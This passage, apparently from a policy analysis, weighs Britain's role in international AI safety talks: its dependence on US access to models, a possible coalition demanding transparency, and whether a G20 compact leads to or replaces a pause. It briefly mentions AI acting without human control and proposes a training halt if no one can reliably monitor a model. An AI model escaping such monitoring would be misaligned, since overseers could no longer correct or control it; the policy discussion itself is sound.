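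Burnham's offer to other countries has the same weakness. Britain can lend them its testers, but American companies and officials decide whether those testers get access to the models. If Burnham campaigned for a halt that Washington opposed, he could lose this access and, with it, much of the reason for his central role in the talks.

Trade adds to the pressure on Britain. The United States is its largest single trading partner, and in December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement with Britain to gain leverage in a dispute over food standards and a British tax on digital companies.

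Britain could rely less on goodwill by setting conditions for access to its market. Stuart Harvey, a technology executive, suggested in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the government consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The threat would be stronger if a coalition of the willing made it together, and the countries that have called for binding safeguards are obvious candidates. A company might accept inspections to keep its customers in twenty countries even if it would refuse them to keep its customers in one.

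Such a coalition could not halt frontier development. Anthropic has already shown, with Mythos 5.1, that a developer can release a model at home and leave foreign customers waiting. A ban on sales would not affect models that companies use only inside their own laboratories, which worry AISI's directors most. The coalition could make developers more open, and its members could agree definitions and test methods that a later treaty would need. If Washington saw it as a hostile bloc, though, members might have less access to American models than before.

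### A step towards a pause, or a substitute for one

Supporters of a moratorium could welcome the compact as a first stage. Incident reports and independent checks would give Washington and Beijing better evidence to share about how dangerous AI is. Evaluators would learn how to inspect frontier companies, and officials would have a forum where they could suggest a halt after a serious accident.

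Ozone protection developed this way. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised only to co-operate on research and exchange information. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the same year, and by 1987 governments had negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The first agreement was weak, but because of it talks were already under way when the evidence became alarming.

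A sceptic could point to the 1992 climate convention, which also began without binding cuts. Global emissions were still rising thirty years later. Governments can cite a signed document as proof that they have acted, and companies that comply with it can argue that nothing more is necessary. AI summits have already become less ambitious once, moving from talk of compulsory "gates" at Bletchley in 2023 to an agenda in Paris in 2025 that sidelined the risks.

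Delay is the more immediate problem. Leaders would sign the compact almost exactly a year after AISI's letter, and AISI's directors think AI research may speed up during that year. According to ITPro, AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber-security tasks AI can complete alone was doubling in less than five months. If that rate continued, AI would be able to complete tasks more than five times as long by the summit. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times, but he has proposed nothing binding for the months in between.

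The compact is unlikely to replace a pause while Trump is in office, because he has already refused one and Britain cannot persuade him to accept one by withholding its own proposal. The risk is greater after January 2029, when a new president who was open to a halt might be told that the G20 had already dealt with AI safety. Britain could guard against this by including a trigger in the standards, requiring developers to stop training a model if independent experts found that nobody could reliably monitor it. The United States might remove the trigger, but Britain could put it in the first draft without American permission or a new law.
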